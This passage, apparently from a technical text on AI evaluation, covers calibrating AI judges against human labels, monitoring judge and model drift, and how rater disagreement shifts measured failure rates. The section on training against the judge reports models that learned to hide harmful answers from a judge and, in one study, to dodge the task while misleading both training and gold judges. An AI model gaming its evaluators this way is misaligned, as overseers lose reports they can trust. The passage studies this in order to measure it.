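The main test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. Four were sensible: a base policy with Llama 3.3 70B, the same policy with a new random seed, one with a different system prompt, and one with the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fifth was instructed to be unhelpful and confusing. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve from the base policy passed the audit on the other three sensible policies. On the unhelpful policy, GPT-5's labels averaged 0.31 below the curve's predictions, which made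 the policy's estimated score unusable, although it still ranked last.

In a separate test on programming tasks, the audit also showed that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065. Collecting new answers from each policy was the right choice. Landesberg and Narayan also tried reweighting the base policy's old answers to represent the other policies, but the base policy seldom writes the kind of answers that the others write, and the resulting rankings were no better than chance, with 47% of pairs in the right order.

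Passing a small audit is not strong evidence. In world B, the average would be 5 points above zero, but an audit with 50 labels would detect the difference only about a fifth of the time, and one with 200 labels about two thirds of the time. The average can also be zero because errors on two kinds of answers cancel. For a release decision, it is safer to use PPI with f(Ŷ) as the prediction, which adds the audit's average to the estimate whatever the test result and includes the average's uncertainty in the interval.

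Landesberg and Narayan report putting 99% of pairs in the right order at one fourteenth of the cost, using trusted labels on 5% of the answers. This does not contradict the factor-two limit of Dorner and colleagues, because the two figures measure different things. One GPT-5 score costs about as much as 16 judge scores. If one judge score costs 1 unit, scoring every answer of all five policies with GPT-5 would cost 5 × 16 = 80 units per prompt. Running the judge on all five costs 5 units, and GPT-5 labels on 5% of the base policy's answers add 0.8. The ratio is 80/5.8, or 13.8, which is presumably the source of the one-fourteenth figure.

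The factor-two limit applies to methods compared at equal precision, whereas the 14-fold saving comes from comparing a small labelled sample with a complete one, which is far more precise. By the same accounting, an evaluator who ignored the judge and averaged GPT-5's scores on a random 5% of each policy's answers would achieve a 20-fold saving.

Part of the saving also comes from using one policy's labels for all five, whereas the theorem assumes that the evaluator collects new labels for each model. Sharing labels is legitimate if the curve carries over to the other policies, but checking this requires more labels. Audits of 50 to 200 labels on each of the other four policies would reduce the saving to a factor of between 9.5 and 12. The target is also different, because Landesberg and Narayan predict another AI model's graded scores, which may be easier to predict than human verdicts.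 Their 99% refers to ordering five policies, one of them deliberately bad, and raw judge scores already put 91% of pairs in the right order on average. However, the intervals from raw scores had 0% coverage, compared with about 95% for the calibrated method on the four sensible policies.

### Has the model changed, or the judge?

A company that monitors a deployed model faces the same problem over time. If the judge's scores drop, the model may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have silently changed the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) distinguishes these explanations using a fixed set of old answers, called anchors, that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the deployed model can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

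The test works like a series of bets. For each anchor, the gap is

g = (judge score − human label + 1)/2,

which lies between 0 and 1, and g₀ is the average gap before monitoring starts. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies it by

1 + λ(g − g₀),

where λ is a stake chosen from earlier results only. With a λ of 1, a gap 0.1 above the old average multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and a gap 0.1 below it by 0.9. If the judge hasn't changed, these bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the monitoring continues and however often someone looks. If the judge has become more lenient, the wealth tends to grow. A second series of bets with the opposite sign detects a harsher judge. With five scoring dimensions and two directions there are ten series, so for a total false-alarm risk of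 10% each needs to reach 100 before it raises an alarm.

A second monitor tracks the deployed model and assumes the judge is correct. When only this monitor raises an alarm, the system waits for a set number of further answers, called the guard window, before attributing the problem to the model. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the window closes, the system attributes the problem to the judge.

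Li tested this on streams of 1,200 answers in which something changed after the first 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, one of them rescored after every fifth answer, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers, or about 100 rescored anchors. With 50 anchors, one rescored after every twentieth answer, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, which consisted of summaries, the 200-anchor setup detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs.

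In a harder test, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores, which made the deployed model appear to get worse. With a guard window of 300 answers, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 120 runs on the summaries. Using too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm. In a simulated version with 50 anchors, the system wrongly identified a healthy model as the cause in 48 of 60 runs, because the second monitor reacted long before the anchors did.

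The same data show why the sequential test matters. A common practice is to run an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores each time a new one arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

The anchors need human labels only once, but they can't detect every kind of concept shift. In World B, the judge applies the same standard as before, but the new model's harmful answers are harder for it to spot. The anchors contain none of these answers, so they don't trigger an alarm. The second monitor doesn't either, because the judge's scores haven't changed. The frozen labels also go out of date if people's own standards change.

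### Monitoring with fresh labels

Detecting that kind of shift takes a steady supply of new labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a monitor that uses only such labels and ignores changes that don't make the model worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a judge to it. At each step, they compute a PPI++ estimate of the current failure rate from a few new labels and a larger batch of judge scores. They average these estimates since deployment and raise an alarm when

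lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment > upper bound on the original rate + tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the evaluator can check it at every step. The weight on the judge may depend only on earlier steps, because a weight chosen from the current labels could bias the estimate. Under these rules, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, with no assumption about how good the judge is or how its errors change. The guarantee holds in finite samples but requires at least one randomly chosen label at every step.

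In one test, the deployed model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered benchmark questions. Each step had one question with a known answer and 15 with only a judge's guess at the answer. Harder questions arrived from step 200, and the average failure rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. With different judge models, the average alarm came between step 509 for the weakest and step 450 for GPT-4.1, so a better judge meant the monitor required dozens fewer labels. Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came about 170 steps after the failure rate passed the permitted level. These tests also allowed a fairly high risk of false alarms, 25% by default, and lowering that risk would delay the alarm further.

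Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 12%, and a model fails on 10% of answers for 1,000 steps and then suddenly on 20%. The average passes 12% only 250 steps after the change, and the monitor still needs enough evidence to detect that. This design suits slow, lasting deterioration. Restarting the average with each release makes more sense for detecting a sudden jump after an update.

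### Training against the judge

In all these cases the judge's errors change by accident. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that a judge scores highly, which pushes the models directly towards answers that the judge overrates.

Suppose the laboratory trains its model to avoid the judge's flags, and the flag rate falls from 12.5% to 1.25%. In the good case, the model has stopped giving nine tenths of the harmful answers that the judge used to catch. It still gives the harmful answers that the judge always missed, which are 2% of all answers, so the true rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. In the bad case, the model gives as many harmful answers as before but words most of them so that the judge clears them, and the true rate is still 10%. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so a calibration from before the training gives an estimate of 3.1% in both. That estimate is nearly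 right in the good case but less than a third of the true rate in the bad one.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm here either. Errors matter when they correlate with something the model can learn to do more often. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt doesn't change how good an answer with a given score is likely to be. Training can change this, because it produces kinds of answers that were rare or absent when people labelled the old sample.

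Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for human raters and supplied "gold" scores from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate these scores, then used the judges to train three models. When the judges scored without reasoning first, they eventually gave most of the trained models the top score of 9, while the models' gold scores rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

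The judges' agreement with the gold scores did not predict which models would collapse. On a measure similar to kappa, a judge with 14 billion parameters and a scoring guide for each request reached 0.90, but models trained against it still collapsed. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring reached 0.86, and models trained against it got high gold scores.

When the researchers read the answers behind those high gold scores, they found that one of the models had learned to avoid the task and mislead the judge about it, and that this fooled the gold judge too. It also fooled GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where this model, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, beat the reference model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. An evaluator who corrected the training judge with labels from gpt-oss-120b would have reported a narrow interval around an excellent score. Replacing people with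 a stronger AI model is therefore not safe here, even if that model took no direct part in the training.

Other training runs show how quickly a correction can become outdated. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from detailed marking schemes and compared those scores with gold scores on a separate set of difficult medical questions. Both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the training score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. A correction measured when the gap was 29 points would later have left an overestimate of 15 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

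*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with known answers, and the model's accuracy began to fall almost at once. Between steps 15 and 45, the training score rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. During training, the correlation between the training score and correctness was close to zero, so using the score would have saved almost no labels, even with a fresh correction.

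In the bad case above, the squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge's verdicts and the human labels also falls, from 0.46 to about 0.04, so PPI++ needs nearly as many new labels as it would without a judge. Evaluators should plan for such a drop when they estimate ρ² from an earlier model.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the judge on new human feedback slows the divergence, but each round helps less than the one before.

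A published rate should use labels of answers from the final version of the model, after all training against the judge has ended. People should also label a good number of the answers that the judge clears. In the two cases above, 100 such answers would contain about two harmful ones if the training had worked and about nine if the model had only learned to hide them from the judge.

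## When human raters disagree or are wrong

New random labels keep the correction up to date, but the estimate still converges to the raters' average judgment, including their errors. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a model falsely claims to have finished work, and the true rate is 2%. The raters miss 30% of these false claims and wrongly flag 1% of the honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers, they flag 140 of the 200 false claims and 98 of the 9,800 honest answers, so the rate measured by the raters is about 2.4%.

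With human labels on all 10,000 answers, a typical 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 2.7%. Such intervals are valid for the human rate, but they contain the true rate of 2% only about 30% of the time, compared with about 92% for the wider intervals from 400 labels. A judge that makes the estimate more precise has the same effect as adding labels.

The raters miss some false claims and flag some honest answers. These errors nearly cancel here, so they look less harmful than they are. About 41% of the answers the raters flag are honest. If the next model made half as many false claims, the raters would flag 1.7% of its answers, a drop of less than a third. They would still flag 1% of the answers from a model that never made a false claim.

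The laboratory could treat its raters as an imperfect test and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to them, which gives (2.38 − 1)/0.69, or 2.0%. But as with a judge, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot when failures are rare. Assuming a rate of 0.5% instead of 1% would give 2.7%.

### Slips, habits and shared mistakes

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide the error in a human label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater and momentary noise. In one of their fact-checking examples, a rater without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong every time, which is a stable tendency. A rater who calls the same claim about Venus true on one occasion and false on another shows momentary noise. They found evidence of all three kinds of error in a dataset where several people had labelled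 the same pairs of sentences.

On a rating scale, errors that are too high as often as too low cancel in the average. They widen the confidence interval, which the standard formula already accounts for. With yes-or-no labels, errors don't cancel when failures are rare, because there are many more good answers to mislabel than failures. If raters choose the wrong label 1% of the time, a true failure rate of 2% appears as almost 3%.

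Stable tendencies matter most when there are few raters. Suppose four raters label 100 random answers each, and the harmful rates that different raters would report have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the laboratory wants to know what raters in general would say, using only these four adds a standard error of 3/√4 = 1.5 points. In the original running example, with a harmful rate of 10%, this raises the total standard error from 1.5 to 2.1 points. More answers per rater or a better judge would not reduce the added error, but using forty raters with ten answers each would reduce it to about 0.5 points.

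Mistakes that all raters share are the most dangerous because the labels contain no sign of them. If every rater misreads the policy in the same way, or is fooled by the same persuasive answer, they will all agree on the wrong label. Finding these mistakes requires evidence other than the labels, such as logs of what the model did.

### What a majority vote estimates

Many evaluators collect several labels per answer and combine them, which changes the target rate, sometimes by a lot. The table shows what the raters in the example above would report under different rules for combining labels, both when their mistakes are independent and when they all make the same mistakes.

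| An answer counts as a false claim if | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| one rater flags it | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| at least one of two raters flags it | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| at least two of three raters flag it | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| both of two raters flag it | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The true rate is 2% throughout. The majority vote removes nearly all the independent false alarms but still misses 22% of the false claims, so its estimate is too low. *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses an AI judge to find errors in scientific hypotheses and compares the judge with a human reference that follows the last rule. The paper describes this as conservative, but for a safety metric it errs in the wrong direction because it understates the failure rate.

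A majority vote also discards minority opinions. Suppose two in five people would find a quarter of a model's answers harmful, and nobody would object to the rest. Single raters would label 10% of the answers harmful on average, but a large panel voting by majority would label none of them harmful. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often a random person would object to an answer, and the second measures how often most people would. A laboratory that uses single raters for one model and panels for the next therefore can't compare the results.

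### More answers or more raters per answer

If the target is the average human label, the best use of a labelling budget depends on two variances. Let B be the variance between answers, meaning the variance of the average verdict that a large crowd would give each answer. Let W be the variance within answers, which comes from raters disagreeing about the same one. If k different raters label each of n random answers, the variance of the overall average is

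(B + W/k)/n.

For yes-or-no labels, W is half the share of answers on which two random raters disagree. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), two people independently judged whether each of 300 answers was a refusal. They disagreed on 11% of the answers, so W was about 0.055, or 22% of the variance of a single label.

For a fixed number of labels, one rater per answer is always best. When Chaganty and colleagues had people rate the overall quality of summaries, W was as large as B. At that ratio, two labels on each of 200 answers give a variance 50% higher than one label on each of 400. A second rater pays off only if new answers are expensive too, for example because each one takes a long run by an AI agent. The best number of raters is then

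k = √[(W/B) × (cost of a new answer)/(cost of a label)],

which is two if W equals B and an answer costs four times as much as a label.

An AI judge makes extra raters per answer more worthwhile, because it can predict part of the variation between answers but none of the disagreement about a single answer. If the variance from disagreement (W) equals the variance between answers (B), even a judge that perfectly predicted the raters' average verdict on each answer would save only half the labels. A laboratory that collects one label per answer can't separate W from B, so it makes sense to have a second person label a random subset.

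### When more than one label is reasonable

Sometimes a single rater would accept more than one label, because the answer lacks context or the instructions don't fully define harm. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most evaluations use forced choice, where raters must pick one label. The alternative is a response set, where they mark every label that could reasonably apply.

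Forcing raters to choose one label hides whether they also found another label reasonable. Suppose 20% of raters call an answer toxic. Those 20% may be sure that it is toxic and the other 80% sure that it isn't, or 40% may find both labels reasonable and half of them happen to choose "toxic". A company that wants to filter out anything that at least 30% of people could reasonably call toxic should keep the answer in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the task specifies what raters should do when they are torn, for example by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions.

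They then tested how the rating format affects which judge looks best, using eight commercial models as judges on 11 tasks covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated people's response sets by varying the probability that someone who chose the negative label also found the positive one reasonable. They took the range of this probability from the judges, whose values varied from 0.10 to 0.53 on one fluency task.

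When judges on the toxicity task were ranked by agreement with people's forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came seventh. When they were ranked by agreement with response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about what to filter. (In the final conference version, Guerdan and colleagues use nine judges, and the largest loss is 31%.) On the fluency task, picking a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points of bias to the estimated share of fluent texts. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

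Since the human response sets are simulated, these results show how much the format could matter if people are as torn between answers as the models are, but not whether people are that torn. With PPI, a badly chosen judge only makes the estimate less precise. Asking the raters the wrong question is worse because it changes the rate being estimated.

A laboratory can make the ambiguity visible by reporting two rates. Suppose raters find 32 of 400 answers clearly harmful, 24 ambiguous and 344 clearly harmless. The harmful rate is 8% if only the clearly harmful answers count and 14% if the ambiguous ones count too, and PPI can give a confidence interval for each rate. Forcing raters to label every answer harmful or harmless would produce a single rate somewhere between the two, such as 10% if they called a third of the ambiguous answers harmful.

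Recent safety audits contain many answers without a clear label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to make models answer harmful requests. Two of the researchers labelled 240 answers as safe, harmful or ambiguous, counting partial compliance as ambiguous. They gave the same label to 80.4% and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 74 safe, 58 harmful and 108 ambiguous, so only 132 answers had a clear yes-or-no label. The best of three judges matched the researchers' label on 103 of them.

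The share of the sample counted as harmful would be 24% if ambiguous answers were treated as harmless and 69% if they were treated as harmful. The sample deliberately includes many answers on which judges disagreed, so ordinary evaluations should have fewer ambiguous cases. Merging "ambiguous" with "safe" also raised agreement between the two raters to 88.8%, so high agreement on a yes-or-no label can partly reflect how ambiguous answers are classified.

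Zbib and colleagues used five categories in their audit. Of 44 answers that didn't effectively refuse a harmful request, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with leaked content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user somewhere safe. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would give 76% more failures than counting only the harmful answers.

Ambiguity may explain only some of the disagreement between people and AI judges. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 people label 3,000 answers, with "ambiguous" as an option. Its judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.64, which rose to 0.67 with partial credit for near misses such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe". *IndicSafe* concludes that many of the differences are borderline cases, but such a small rise is weak evidence for that.

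### When the judge is more reliable than the raters

Suppose an AI judge reads the logs of the model's actions and correctly identifies every false claim, while the human raters see only the answers. The judge reports the true rate of 2%, and PPI wrongly adjusts it to 2.4%. Measured against the human labels, this perfect judge has a sensitivity of only 59% and a kappa of 0.63, and using it would reduce the number of human labels needed by just 40%. A laboratory that chose its judge by these figures might prefer one that makes the same mistakes as the raters.

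*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that prediction-powered methods assume an expert who reads a text can assign its true label, which fails if the text lacks the necessary information. More careful reading won't help in that case, because the raters need the logs as well as the text.

Two 2026 studies compare judges with individual raters. In *EUDAIMONIA*, which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people labelled 90 answers between them, and the judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. *Chain of Risk* reports similar results on 80 safety examples and calls its judges a reliable proxy for human safety judgments.

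How much this proves depends on whether mistakes are shared. Suppose raters are right with probability h and the judge with probability a, and all their mistakes are independent. The judge's agreement with a rater minus the agreement between two raters is then

(a − h)(2h − 1).

If raters are right more than half the time, a judge may agree with them more often than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than they are. It may also do so because it has learned to predict the most common human opinion, in which case it would repeat every mistake that most people make. Agreement figures can't separate these two explanations. To do that, the laboratory has to check the cases where the judge and the raters differ, and a random sample where they agree, against better evidence than either had.

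Dropping the human labels would be a mistake even when the judge seems better than the raters. The estimate would then include the judge's errors, and trained models have learned to fool even strong judges. Showing raters the judge's verdict and reasoning could help them spot what they missed, but they may simply defer to the judge. That would shrink the measured judge bias even if the judge was wrong.

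### Expert and adjudicated labels

If ordinary raters are unreliable, the laboratory can use labels from experts, or from an adjudicator who reviews the raters' verdicts and makes the final decision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard in fields that involve normative judgment, such as safety and mental health. Experts know more, and the laboratory can hold them to a written policy. They also cost more, so most laboratories can afford to have them label only some of the answers.

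Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how to combine all three sources. The judge scores every answer, ordinary raters label a random subset, and an adjudicator reviews a random part of that subset. Taking the raters' labels or their majority vote as the truth would carry their bias into the estimate. Instead, they apply inverse-probability weighting a second time, so that each rater-labelled answer gets the corrected label

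m + (A − m)/v if the adjudicator reviewed it, or just m otherwise.

Here A is the adjudicator's verdict, v is the chance of a review, and m is a prediction of A from the raters' labels and the judge's score. The corrected label then replaces Y in the usual correction of the judge.

In the example with false claims, raters flag 238 of 10,000 answers. Suppose experts with access to the logs review a random half of those (119) and a random tenth of the other 9,762 (976). They overturn 49 of the flags and find 6 false claims that the raters missed. Taking the rater's label as m, the corrected total is

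238 − 49 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 200,

or 2.0%. As with judges, reviewing only flagged answers would miss the other failures and give 1.4%, and reviewing only disputed ones would leave every shared mistake in place. Chew and Williams allow more reviews of disputed answers, but every answer with rater labels needs some known chance of a review.

The method makes no assumption about how the raters make mistakes. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments with real crowd labels, its intervals kept their stated coverage, and its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with adjudicated labels alone. Achieving the same reduction with only adjudicated labels would take roughly 23% to 45% more of them. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) avoids the need for error-free labels by using several imperfect ones per item, but this requires extra assumptions that random sampling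 can't guarantee.

Adjudicators can be wrong too, so their labels are not a gold standard either. Chew and Williams accept this for subjective tasks. They define the truth as the label that the adjudication procedure would assign, and say that any claim about harm itself requires the further assumption that the procedure captures it. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that agreement with a chosen reference covers only one aspect of validity. They cite work on labeling social media posts, where annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who didn't.

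Using a second panel to check the first is expensive, but a few labels are enough to reveal a large difference between them. If two independent panels label the same 200 random answers and one rates 6% harmful while the other rates 14% harmful, the choice of panel matters more than any improvement the laboratory could make to the AI judge.
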